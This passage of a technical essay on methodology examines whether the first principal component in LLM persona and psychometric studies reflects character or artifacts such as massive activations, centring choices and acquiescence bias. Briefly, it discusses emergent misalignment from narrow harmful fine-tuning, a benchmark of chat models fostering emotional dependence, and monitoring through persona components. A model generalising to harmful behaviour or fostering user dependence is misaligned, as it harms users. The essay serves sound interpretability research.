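| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layer 4 | 93.3% | 3.8–4.6% |
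| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 4.1–4.6% |
| After the final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

PC1 holds about 93% of the variance at layers 3 to 6, so it is most dominant around the middle of the network, where persona researchers often take their activations. The comparison also shows that an untrained network is a poor null model for a persona study. If PC1 held 93% of the variance in a trained model and 4% to 5% in untrained copies, a researcher could reasonably conclude that training had produced the component, but the component may have nothing to do with character.

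This PC1 contains little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognise a passage's sentiment, news topic or emotion from its average activation. With the whole activation, the classifiers were right 79% to 86% of the time, depending on the model, and removing PC1 made almost no difference. With PC1 alone, they were right 38% to 40% of the time, compared with about 35% for guessing.

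Even so, the models depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan fixed the PC1 coordinate at its average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same to PC2 or a random direction changed it by less than 0.01. This PC1 would therefore pass a causal test that used both of the usual controls. In Llama-3.1-8B, the loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61, but it returned to 2.60 when they used a separate average for each token position. The model needed a large value at the right token position, but that value did not have to depend on the text. A causal test of a persona component should therefore measure changes in character, because general damage to the model's predictions could come from disrupting a value like this one.

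### What averaging over tokens removes

Lu and colleagues compute role vectors by averaging activations over the response tokens, so the first token of the conversation is never included. Excluding it matters a great deal in some models. The next table shows PC1's share of the variance in passages of up to 128 tokens, before and after Delisle and Tan excluded the first token.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
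|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In Gemma-2-2B, also excluding the special tokens that mark the input's structure lowers the share to 14.9%. In Qwen-2.5-7B and the Pythia models, massive activations evidently also occur at other tokens, so averaging over responses may not avoid them.

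The results for Qwen3-8B-Base are more reassuring about the Assistant Axis study, which used a larger model from the same generation. At an early layer, removing the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activation vectors cut PC1's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. The first token of each 128-token sequence would make up 0.78% of all tokens, so the removed tokens were probably mostly first tokens.

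A massive activation on one token can still affect the average over a response. Suppose one token in each response is 200 units from zero along some direction, where one unit is the normal variation between tokens. It adds 2 to the average of a 100-token response and 0.5 to the average of a 400-token response. If every response has the same length, it adds the same amount to every role, and subtracting the mean across roles removes it. But if ghosts write 100 tokens and consultants write 400, their role vectors will differ by 1.5 units along this direction, and averaging over more responses will not reduce the difference.

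PC1 in the Assistant Axis study is unlikely to be a massive activation in its extreme form. Every model needed at least four components to reach 70% of the variance, so PC1 explains less than 70%. The persona components also explained at most about a third of the variance in ordinary chat responses. They would have explained much more if one direction had dominated those activations and PC1 had aligned with it. An oversized coordinate could still contribute part of PC1, particularly in Gemma, where PC1 is largest.

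PC1's share of variance also depends on text length. In Pythia-160M, PC1 explained 87.6% of the variance with 128-token passages, 66.6% with 512-token passages and 33.0% with 2,049-token passages, because first tokens make up a smaller fraction of the tokens in longer passages. Shares from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless both recorded similar tokens from texts of similar length.

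### When random directions look alike

Researchers judge whether two directions are unusually similar by comparing their cosine with the cosines of random directions. This test is too easy to pass if the random directions are drawn uniformly from the whole space. For the Assistant Axis, a typical random cosine is 0.014, so almost any cosine looks large. A stricter test, the covariance-matched null, draws random vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so they tend to point where the data vary.

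*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that this null loses power in models with massive activations. If one direction holds 95% of the variance, nearly every random vector points along it, one way or the other. Two random vectors that are each one standard deviation out along that direction have an absolute cosine of about 0.95, so even a strong real relationship will not look unusual.

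The three models in the table have similar sizes but very different geometry. The second column gives the largest coordinate's share of the variance, and the third gives the cosine that only 5% of random pairs exceed. The last two columns give the participation ratio, or effective number of dimensions, before and after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation.

| Model | Largest coordinate | Random cosine, 95th percentile | Dimensions, raw | Dimensions, standardised |
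|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 0.995 | 1.0 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0.90 | 1.5 | 89 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |

We can use the participation ratio to put limits on PC1. If the components' shares of the variance are $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ and the ratio is $P$, then $\sum s_i^2 = 1/P$. This sum is at least $s_1^2$ and at most $s_1$, so

$$\frac{1}{P} \le s_1 \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{P}}$$

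With a ratio of 1.5, Llama's PC1 must account for between 67% and 82% of the variance, although its largest coordinate accounts for only 32%. PC1 probably combines several oversized coordinates that rise and fall together.

The lowest cosine between PC1 and the contrast vector in the Assistant Axis study was 0.71, which would be far above the threshold in OLMo-3 but below it in the other two models. We can't use these thresholds to judge whether 0.71 is unusual in the Assistant Axis study, because they come from different models and from activations that weren't averaged into role vectors, so a persona study would have to compute its own thresholds.

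Oversized coordinates also inflate the similarity between real directions. Reblitz-Richardson computed two contrast vectors in Qwen, one from material about ethics and one from separate moral material, and found a cosine of 0.90 between them. Some of that similarity might come from the shared subject, but Reblitz-Richardson attributes it to the oversized coordinates. The cosine between PC1 and an Assistant contrast vector could be too high for the same reason, so it is worth recomputing after standardising.

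Standardising gives every coordinate a variance of 1. Suppose that one coordinate has a variance of 1,000 and is unrelated to character, while ten others have a variance of 1 each and pairwise correlations of 0.5 because of a common trait. In the raw data, PC1 is the large coordinate and explains 99% of the variance. After standardising, the ten correlated coordinates produce an eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, out of a total variance of 11. PC1 is now the direction of the trait and explains 50% of the variance.

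Standardising cannot help where the activations really vary in few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson found raw participation ratios of only 8.6 to 14.7 in four models at the last tokens before the model's answer. Over the text of the request, the ratios were 27 to 97 in the three models measured at both positions. In OLMo-3, the largest coordinate held only 0.2% of the variance at the last tokens, so massive activations did not cause its low ratio. Persona vectors taken at the last token of the prompt may therefore have a fairly large PC1 whichever characters the model is playing.

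Reblitz-Richardson noticed the problem at this position because a positive control failed. Directions for moral content, which should have scored high on a test for moral content, scored 0.40 to 0.47, below the random directions' 95th percentile of 0.557. A persona study could run a similar check by leaving out a role, computing the components from the others, and testing whether the omitted role lies closer to those components than random directions do. If it doesn't, a low score for the Assistant would also be uninformative.

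### The vector subtracted before PCA

PCA measures spread around whatever point the researcher subtracts. Suppose that the $N$ role vectors $x_i$ have mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the researcher subtracts some other vector $c$. Writing each difference as $(x_i - \mu) + (\mu - c)$ gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - c)(x_i - c)^{\top} = \Sigma + (\mu - c)(\mu - c)^{\top}$$

The cross terms vanish because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) derives this relation for $c = 0$ and also treats weighted means.

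The extra term adds the squared length of the offset $\mu - c$ to the apparent variance along the offset, and adds nothing at right angles to it. Once the squared length exceeds the largest real variance $\lambda_1$, PC1 has to turn towards the offset. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, give a bound on how far for $c = 0$, and the same argument works for any $c$. In a slightly simplified form, the angle $\theta$ between PC1 and the offset satisfies

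$$\cos^2\theta \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{\lambda_1}{\lVert \mu - c \rVert^2}$$

If the squared offset is twice the largest real variance, the cosine is at least 0.71. At ten times, it is at least 0.95.

The four role vectors from the first worked example, (7,6), (3,4), (6,7) and (4,3), have a mean of (5,5) and a variance of 4.5 along (1,1) and 0.5 along (1,−1). The table shows what happens when we subtract other vectors from them.

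| Vector subtracted | Offset | Direction of PC1 | Share of PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5,5), the mean | (0,0) | (1,1) | 90% |
| (0,0) | (5,5) | (1,1) | 99% |
| (6,4) | (−1,1) | (1,1) | 64% |
| (8,5) | (−3,0) | about (0.98, 0.21) | 85% |
| (8,2) | (−3,3) | (1,−1) | 80% |

In the last row, PC1 is the direction along which the characters differ least. It explains 80% of the "variance" only because all four characters lie on the same side of (8,2).

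Without centring, PC1 is nearly parallel to the mean activation whenever that mean is large compared with the differences between roles. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) reports that the first component of uncentred data is almost parallel to the mean in practice, and *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026) gives this as a reason for centring. Role vectors should have a large mean because they all come from one model answering the same questions.

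Researchers can leave the mean in by accident. Software that computes a covariance matrix usually subtracts the mean automatically. But with thousands of coordinates, researchers often use singular value decomposition, which finds the same components faster but requires them to subtract the mean themselves. Kim and You show that the mistake can be hard to see. On a standard dataset of iris flowers, the plots with and without centring look very similar, although most of the points have moved.

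If the researcher subtracts the default Assistant's vector, perhaps because it seems a natural zero point, the offset runs from the Assistant to the average character. This is almost exactly the contrast vector with its sign reversed. An "Assistant axis" will then appear as PC1 if the Assistant is far enough from the average character.

For example, suppose the Assistant is two standard deviations from the mean along the real PC1, and the contrast vector has a cosine of 0.71 with PC1. The offset is then 2/0.71 = 2.8 standard deviations long, and its squared length is 7.9 times the largest real variance. By the bound above, the new PC1 would have a cosine of at least 0.93 with the contrast vector, even though the model and the role vectors had not changed.

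Lu and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the mean of the role vectors, so the match between PC1 and the contrast vector in the Assistant Axis study is not a result of centring on the Assistant. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* follows the same procedure at each layer. Lu and colleagues describe their vectors as "standardized", but the only step they report is subtracting the mean. A reader might assume that they also put the coordinates on a common scale, which would have protected PC1 from oversized coordinates.

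PC1 can still align with the mean activation after we subtract the correct mean. Delisle and Tan centred their data, but PC1 in Pythia-1.4B still had a cosine of 0.949 with the mean. This happens when the activations are mostly longer and shorter versions of the same vector, because the mean and the direction of greatest spread then both lie along that vector. In the second row of the table, for example, PC1 lies along (1,1) whether or not we subtract the mean.

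### Two models or conditions in one analysis

Pooling two sets of role vectors, such as vectors from a model before and after further training, has the same effect as including two clusters of roles in one list. The shift between the sets' means adds $p(1-p)$ times its squared length to the variance, where $p$ is one set's share of the data. Subtracting the overall mean does not remove this extra variance, because that mean lies between the two sets. With equal shares, the extra variance is a quarter of the shift's squared length, so the variance along the shift is certain to exceed that along a perpendicular PC1 once the shift is more than twice as long as the standard deviation along that PC1.

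We can see this by adding a second copy of the four role vectors, each shifted by (3,−3). The shift has a squared length of 18, so it adds 4.5 to the variance of 0.5 along (1,−1), making 5. The variance along (1,1) is still 4.5. PC1 now separates the two copies and explains 53% of the variance, although the characters differ from one another in the same way within each copy.

This could easily mislead researchers who study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. In comparisons of role vectors from before and after such training, a single shift shared by all the roles has made up most of the change. If researchers pooled the two sets of vectors, PC1 could well be this shift, with the original model at one end and the misaligned model at the other. They might then call PC1 a misalignment axis.

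However, control models that stayed aligned after fine-tuning also showed a shared shift, so the shift alone is not evidence of misalignment. How far the default Assistant moves beyond the typical role may be more informative. It tended to move further in the more misaligned models, although these experiments included only a few fine-tuned models in each family.

Researchers can compare how characters differ in the two models by subtracting each model's own mean before pooling, or by running PCA on each model separately and comparing the components. Lu and colleagues took the second approach with the base and instruct versions of Gemma. The shift between the models may also be worth studying, but researchers should measure it directly and compare it with the shift from harmless fine-tuning.

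The same caution applies to pooling two prompt formats or two languages. Yoo and colleagues computed role vectors in English and Swahili. The two sets would probably differ by a large shift, so PC1 of the pooled data might separate the languages rather than the characters.

### Norm, unit length and standardised coordinates

Three checks can show whether PC1 depends on the scale of the activations without requiring new responses from the model. Lee (2026) used two of them on Gemma 3 4B in *When Language Describes the Impossible*. He gave the model 85 statements to classify as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. At layer 12, PC1 explained 92.2% of the variance.

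Lee first compared each statement's position on PC1 with the norm, or length, of its activation vector. The correlation was 0.99995. To see why this is informative, write $\hat\mu$ for the mean scaled to length 1. When the vectors differ from their mean by much less than the mean's own length,

$$\lVert x \rVert \approx \lVert \mu \rVert + \hat\mu \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The norm is then almost the same as position along the mean activation. A correlation near 1 means that PC1 ranks the vectors by how much of their shared component each one has.

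He then scaled every vector to length 1 and repeated the PCA, and PC1's share of the variance fell to 26.1%, so most of its dominance had come from differences in length. The plot of the first two components showed no clear clusters for the four types of statement, even though a classifier trained on the whole vector could separate coherent from incoherent statements at this layer with a balanced accuracy of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance.

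A high correlation between PC1 and the norm doesn't rule out a character dimension, because a model might produce longer vectors for some characters than for others. If evaluators and consultants are still at one end of PC1 and bards and ghosts at the other after the vectors are scaled to unit length, differences in length were not responsible for that order.

Scaling to unit length fails when only some of the vectors contain a massive activation. The vector (200, 1, 2) becomes roughly (1, 0.005, 0.01), while (0, 1, 2) becomes (0, 0.45, 0.89). The scaled vectors are still far apart because of the first coordinate. Standardising the coordinates handles this better, so both steps are worth doing.

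Reblitz-Richardson computes the standard deviations from a separate sample of activations at matching token positions, leaving out the tokens where the massive activations occur. For role vectors, the matching sample would be averages over ordinary responses. But standardising gives coordinates that contain only noise the same weight as informative ones, and it would weaken a real character dimension that depended on a few high-variance coordinates.

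Another option is to remove every coordinate that holds more than 5% of the variance, but this can lead to a different conclusion from standardising. Reblitz-Richardson used both methods to test whether the direction for refusing requests overlaps with moral content. After standardising, refusal scored 0.20 and the control directions 0.10, so refusal seemed to overlap more than the controls. After removing the large coordinates, refusal scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55, so refusal seemed to overlap less. When the results conflict like this, Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or the token position, because adjusting the null cannot fix the measurement.

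For the Assistant Axis, one could run PCA on the raw, unit-length and standardised role vectors, then compare the order of the roles on the leading component, the Assistant's position and the component's cosine with the contrast vector. One should recompute the contrast vector from activations scaled the same way each time, since the original may still contain the oversized coordinates. If all three versions put similar roles at the ends, the component does not depend on the scale of a few coordinates. If the Assistant is at one end in the raw version only, the result probably reflects those coordinates more than character.

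## Psychological testing: a general factor without a single cause

A persona component could be a sum of many separate properties even if it reappears with other characters and in other models, and does not depend on centring, scale or a few oversized coordinates. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether the same is true of the first component of intelligence tests, which is large, stable and easy to replicate.

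In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well on one test tended to do well on the others. He explained this with a general factor, g, that contributes to every test, plus a specific factor for each test. The general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the differences between people on a cognitive test.

### Why positive correlations produce a large PC1

Suppose that $p$ tests all correlate with one another at $\rho$, and that every test has a variance of 1. The covariance matrix then has 1 everywhere on its diagonal and $\rho$ everywhere else. Multiplying it by (1,1,…,1) gives $1+(p-1)\rho$ in every position, so (1,1,…,1) is an eigenvector. The total variance is $p$, so for positive $\rho$ the share of PC1 is

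$$\frac{1+(p-1)\rho}{p}$$

With seven tests and a correlation of 0.3, PC1 explains 2.8/7, or 40%, of the variance. Each of the other six components has an eigenvalue of $1-\rho$ and explains 10%. PC1 therefore explains four times as much variance as any other component, although scores on one test account for only 9% of the variance in scores on another.

With 45 tests and the same correlation, PC1 explains 32% of the variance and is 20 times as large as the next component. Adding tests makes PC1 larger relative to the next component even if the correlation stays the same. The formula also doesn't depend on why the tests correlate.

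### Thomson's bonds

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in 1916 that a general factor was not the only possible explanation. In the mature version of his theory, the mind has a large number of small, independent abilities, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Tredoux (2025), in a commentary on the dispute, sets out the algebra. If there are $N$ bonds and test $i$ draws on a share $s_i$ of them, two tests have $s_i s_j N$ bonds in common on average, and their expected correlation is

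$$r_{ij} = \frac{s_i s_j N}{\sqrt{s_i N}\,\sqrt{s_j N}} = \sqrt{s_i s_j}$$

For example, if each of seven tests draws on a random 300 of 1,000 bonds, any two tests share about 90 bonds. They therefore correlate at about 90/300, or 0.3, and PC1 explains about 40% of the variance. The chance that a particular bond contributes to all seven tests is 0.3⁷, or about 0.0002, so most likely none of the 1,000 bonds does. PC1 nevertheless looks the same as it would if a single general ability contributed to every test.

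Spearman had a stricter check than the size of the first factor. If every correlation is the product of two tests' loadings on g, then $r_{13}r_{24}$ must equal $r_{14}r_{23}$ for any four tests. Thomson's model also passes this check, because its correlations are products too, $\sqrt{s_i s_j}$, where $s_i$ is the share of bonds that test $i$ draws on. If four tests draw on 64%, 36%, 25% and 16% of the bonds, then $r_{13}r_{24}$ is 0.40 × 0.24 and $r_{14}r_{23}$ is 0.32 × 0.30, and both are 0.096. Checking for local independence doesn't rule out Thomson's model either, because fitting a single factor to these correlations and removing it leaves almost no correlation, even though no single cause exists.

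Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the idea in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. A later paper, *Measuring mental capacity*, concludes that the bonds and factor models are statistically indistinguishable but offer very different interpretations of how the brain works. The online notes *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggest a possible way to distinguish them. A model with fewer factors than tests confines people's expected scores to a space with fewer dimensions than there are tests, while a model with more bonds than tests does not. Noise in the scores would blur this difference, so the proposal is more a research idea than a practical method.

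An intervention could also help tell the two models apart. In Spearman's model, a cause affects either every test or only one. In the example of Thomson's model, a typical bond affects two of the seven tests. Steering along a persona PC1 would not distinguish the models, because if PC1 is a sum, adding it to the activations changes many properties at once, and the behaviours shift together as they would with a single trait. Steering along narrower directions would be more informative. If each direction shifts several of the behaviours but not the rest, PC1 is probably a sum.

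### What the defence of g establishes

Tredoux sides with Spearman and argues that Thomson assumed the general ability he was trying to explain away. On this view, a bond that can add points on any test is already a small piece of general ability, and the share of bonds that a test draws on is the test's loading on g. Tredoux also finds the model implausible as an account of thinking, because complex problems require many steps in the right order, not just more bonds.

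The first objection is partly right, because positive correlations do show that the tests have causes in common. Tests that drew on separate pools of bonds would not correlate. In the example with 1,000 bonds, PC1 correlates at 0.87 with the total of all the bonds, exactly as strongly as it would correlate with a single general ability. One could reasonably call that total "general ability", but nothing in the mind has to correspond to it, and no single change would raise all of it.

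Defenders of g also point out that it predicts school grades and job performance, that twin studies find it substantially heritable, and that it reappears when people take a different set of tests. This is good evidence against the idea that g is an accident of one set of tests. However, we would expect the same results from a sum of bonds:

- The sum predicts performance on anything that draws on the same bonds.
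- If half of the variance in every bond is genetic, so is half of the variance in their sum.
- If a second set of seven tests draws its own random 300 bonds per test, its PC1 correlates at 0.75 with the first one. With 20 tests in each set, the correlation is 0.90. A single general ability would give the same two figures.

A persona PC1 that reappears with an independent list of characters and predicts harmful answers would be in a similar position. Researchers could use it to monitor a model without knowing whether it reflected a single trait. They would need to know that before assuming that training against one of the harmful behaviours it predicts would reduce the others.

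### Rotation

PC1 can also blend a few traits. Suppose people take three verbal and three spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.6 and tests of different kinds at 0.3. PC1 weights all six equally and explains 52% of the variance, while PC2 contrasts verbal with spatial tests and explains 22%.

The two components define a plane, and we can describe that plane with any other pair of axes. Changing the axes is called rotation, and it became a central problem in the multiple factor analysis that the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed in the 1930s. In the table, a loading is a test's correlation with an axis, and the rotated axes are PC1 and PC2 turned by 45 degrees.

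| | PC1 | PC2 | Rotated axis 1 | Rotated axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading of each verbal test | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Loading of each spatial test | 0.72 | −0.47 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Variance explained | 52% | 22% | 37% | 37% |

Both pairs explain the same 73% of the variance and reproduce the correlations equally well. We would report a dominant general ability and a minor difference in style if we used the first pair, but two equally important abilities if we used the second. PCA returns the first pair, but causes need not lie along the direction of greatest variance.

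Thurstone also allowed axes that are not perpendicular. In this example, an axis through the middle of each group of tests would correspond to one kind of test, and the axes would have a correlation of 0.41. So when all the items load on PC1 in the same direction and PC2 separates them into two sensible groups, two correlated traits are a serious alternative to one general trait.

### When the first factor is a way of answering

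People's answers to personality questionnaires also depend on how they use the response scale. Some people agree with most statements whatever the content (acquiescence), and some choose the answers that make them look good (socially desirable responding). In the 1950s and 1960s, psychologists argued about whether the first factor of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire, reflected one of these habits or real differences in psychological adjustment.

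Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) give a simple model of the problem in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. The answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait, $b_i$ is a bias towards one end of the scale, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for an item like "I worry about things", where agreement indicates neuroticism, and −1 for a reverse-keyed item like "I keep my cool".

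On a five-point scale, a neurotic respondent with $\theta = 4$ and no bias answers these two items with 4 and 2. A respondent with an average trait level of $\theta = 3$ and a bias of 1 answers 4 and 4. If the questionnaire contains only items like the first, the two respondents get the same score.

A ten-item questionnaire shows how this bias affects PC1. Suppose the variance across respondents is 1 for the bias, 0.25 for the trait, and 1 for the noise in each item. If no item is reverse-keyed, the trait and the bias push all ten answers in the same direction. PC1 then explains 60% of the variance, but the trait accounts for only a fifth of the variance the answers share. If five items are reverse-keyed, the trait and the bias fall on separate components. PC1 reflects the bias and explains 49% of the variance, while PC2 reflects the trait and explains 16%.

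Reverse-keyed items do not separate a trait from social desirability. Someone who wants to appear calm will deny worrying and also claim to keep cool, which is how a calm person answers. Researchers need other evidence to tell the two people apart.

### Language models' answers to questionnaires

Meyer and colleagues gave personality and risk-preference tests to 56 chat models and compared the results with those from large human samples. They analysed the models' answers, not their activations, and treated each model as one respondent. PC1 in a study like this therefore describes differences between models, whereas in the Assistant Axis study it describes differences between characters played by one model.

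Meyer and colleagues first compared each respondent's average answers to normal and reverse-keyed items. Across respondents, the two averages should be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in bias. Across five personality traits, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 in people and between +0.61 and +0.81 in models. They estimate that bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the variance between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people.

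The bias also makes questionnaires look reliable. In the models, items correlated at 0.61 on average on tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, and at about zero on balanced tests. If every pair of items on a 20-item questionnaire correlated at 0.61, PC1 would explain 63% of the variance. A researcher could easily mistake that component for a strong personality trait.

Most of the models were fairly small, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and five of them gave the same answer to every personality item. The ten proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23, about half the open models' 0.48 but still above the average person's 0.09. So the problem is smaller in more capable models, though the sample is too small to say by how much.

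By contrast, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that repeated tests produce profiles with stable information about which model is answering, although a model is harder to recognise across languages than within one. The two results are compatible because Meyer and colleagues found that the biases are themselves stable within a model, so a profile can identify a model reliably without measuring the traits named in the questionnaire.

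#### One dimension of self-report, or two

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and computed one score per questionnaire, using the first factor or component of its items. PC1 of the 45 scores explained 47.1% of the variance between models, and PC2 explained 12.0%. By the formula, PC1 would explain the same share if all 45 scores correlated with each other at 0.46.

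PC1 correlated strongly with the score from an inventory designed to detect socially desirable responding (|r| = 0.91). That score was also the first factor of the models' answers, so it may not measure desirability as it would in people. To study PC1's meaning more directly, three raters judged 289 items without seeing the models' answers. Models towards one end of PC1 agreed more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. Together, six rated properties explained only 22.1% of the variance in how items related to PC1.

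In a second paper, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same answers item by item. PC1 explained only 19.2% of the variance, PC2 8.4% and PC3 5.1%. PC1's share had been higher for the questionnaire scores because combining items into scores removed much of the variation that the items did not share.

To decide how many components to keep, the researchers ran PCA separately on random halves of the models and on answers collected under two different instructions. The table shows how closely each component matched its counterpart, with 1 being a perfect match.

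| Comparison | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves of the models | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Two instructions for answering as itself | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

They kept two components, although PC2 is only moderately stable with 25 models in each half. They then rotated the pair with varimax, which looks for axes on which each item loads either strongly or hardly at all. One rotated axis, A, consists of claims to distress, loss of control and risky ambitions, and the other, B, of claims to warmth, absorption and meaning. The first paper's score for the single dimension correlates at 0.86 with PC1, 0.79 with A and 0.64 with B. So PC1 appears to be a blend of A and B, like the blend of verbal and spatial ability.

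The rotation almost included an artifact of how the questionnaires number their answers. On some, 1 means "strongly agree", and on others it means "strongly disagree". This difference alone predicted the average loading of a questionnaire's items on PC2 at r = 0.54, and items with nearly the same meaning landed at opposite ends. After the researchers recoded all answers so that higher numbers meant agreement, the correlation fell to 0.05. The models' positions did not change, because reversing an item reverses both its score and its weight, so the two changes cancel. But the artifact would have misled anyone who interpreted the component by reading its items, which is also how researchers usually interpret persona components.

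Axis A still has the problem that Meyer and colleagues describe. Agreement raised the score on 226 of the items that belonged clearly to A and disagreement on only 14, and A correlated at 0.89 with acquiescence. Acquiescence doesn't seem to explain all of A, though. The 12 models lowest on A agreed with distress items at 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 when answering as themselves, but at 0.41 when simulating a person. A general reluctance to agree would have affected both scores. The 12 highest models scored 0.54 and 0.55, which is less informative because a model that largely ignored the items' content might also stay near the middle in both conditions.

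The best evidence for two dimensions comes from comparing models before and after further training. Plisiecki and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire and gave it to 67 pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained further as an assistant. Scores on B rose in 62 pairs, by 0.20 on average. Scores on A rose by only 0.04 on average, with large changes in both directions. After adjusting for changes in acquiescence, the changes in A and B were uncorrelated.

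If A and B were two expressions of one trait, we would expect training to move them together. Rotation cannot provide this kind of evidence. However, the base models had to choose from the numbers on the scale, while most of the trained models answered in ordinary chat format, so some of the rise in B could come from the change of format.

### Ratings of conversations

Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) ran PCA on ratings by language models. Their benchmark, *CoMPASS*, tests whether chat models encourage users to form an emotional attachment to them. A version of Claude played users who became increasingly attached over up to 12 turns. The same version and a second model scored each of the chat model's replies from 0 to 3 on seven signals, such as accepting that it has feelings or encouraging the user to depend on it. The study covers 800 conversations with eight chat models.

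All seven signals load on PC1 in the same direction, with weights between 0.30 and 0.44. If the signals all correlated equally with one another, each would have a weight of 1/√7, or about 0.38. PC2 separates encouraging dependence from accepting human qualities. Singh and colleagues interpret PC1 as confirming that their overall score is valid, and PC2 as evidence that the two kinds of behaviour are distinct.

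The claim about the overall score is too strong. Positive correlations are enough to produce such a PC1, and this study has several possible sources of them. The conversations include both calm controls and ones where the user applied every kind of pressure at once, which should raise many signals together. The eight models' average scores also vary widely, from 0.139 to 0.987. A judge that is strict or lenient about a whole conversation would also tend to move all seven ratings in the same direction.

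The two judges differed greatly in strictness. One gave a 0 to 52.4% of replies and the other to 8.9%. Their rankings of the conversations correlated at 0.80 across the whole study, but at an average of only 0.47 among conversations with the same model, so much of their agreement was about which models were worse.

Researchers could test the general dimension by subtracting the average for each model and type of conversation from the ratings, then running PCA on what remains. They could also correlate one judge's ratings on some signals with the other judge's ratings on the rest. If PC1 remained similar in both tests, neither the mix of conversations nor the strictness of a single judge could explain it. PC1 could still be a sum of separate habits, as in Thomson's model.

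### Trait directions in activations

In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) computed 385 trait directions from the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. Each direction runs between two opposite poles, such as warm and cold. For each pole, the model answered everyday scenarios as fictional characters known for that trait, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two poles.

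PC1 of these directions explains 37% of the variance, PC2 explains 22%, and PC3 less than 10%. The strongest traits on PC1 concern intellectual refinement, such as knowledgeable versus ignorant and precise versus vague, while those on PC2 concern warmth, such as kind versus cruel. In the trait analysis by Lu and colleagues, the top traits on PC1 included calm and methodical, so a different trait list and method gave a somewhat different first dimension.

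To compare the model with people, Geng and colleagues used 77 million ratings of fictional characters by volunteers. They computed how strongly each pair of traits correlates across characters, and compared this with how similar the model's directions for those two traits are. The two measures correlated at 0.77. The correlation was 0.71 after they removed pairs from groups of near-synonyms, and 0.61 after they removed PC1 from the model's directions. The match therefore involves many traits and does not depend on a single large component.

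However, these results do not show that the model itself has two main traits. The researchers told the model which trait to express, so the directions reflect how it portrays a warm or an ignorant character. If "kind" and "forgiving" are close in meaning, the model should write similar responses for both, and their directions will be close whatever the model's own character is like.

The human ratings have the same limitation. They record people's impressions of characters, and people may assume that a kind character is also forgiving because they associate the two words. The researchers' conclusion that the structure is latent in language seems the best reading. A model that learned how people describe one another could reproduce that structure without having any stable personality.

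When the model read quoted dialogue from 256 characters it had not played in the experiment, the trait profiles from its activations had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings. The quotes contained almost no trait words, so the directions must also reflect how people with these traits speak. The method failed for characters who speak differently from how they behave. For example, Little John's blunt lines produced a cold and selfish profile, although people rate him as a warm companion. This suggests that the directions partly measure manner of speech, which might also explain the Assistant Axis.

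Earlier research on human impressions described the two dimensions as social good versus bad and intellectual good versus bad. These axes can also be rotated and still describe the same plane equally well, and an axis halfway between them would be roughly good versus bad overall. PCA on this list of traits gives refinement and warmth, but a list with more traits that are both clever and kind could give a first component that looks like social desirability. The study covers one model and has no causal test, so we don't know whether the model uses either axis when it writes.

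### Emotion directions: valence and arousal

Psychologists often arrange emotions on two dimensions, valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated). Several 2026 studies find a similar arrangement in language models' activations. The most detailed, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026), repeats an earlier analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this time using the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Gemma read 205,200 short stories written by Claude, each depicting one of 171 emotions. Each emotion's vector is the average activation for its stories minus the average over all emotions.

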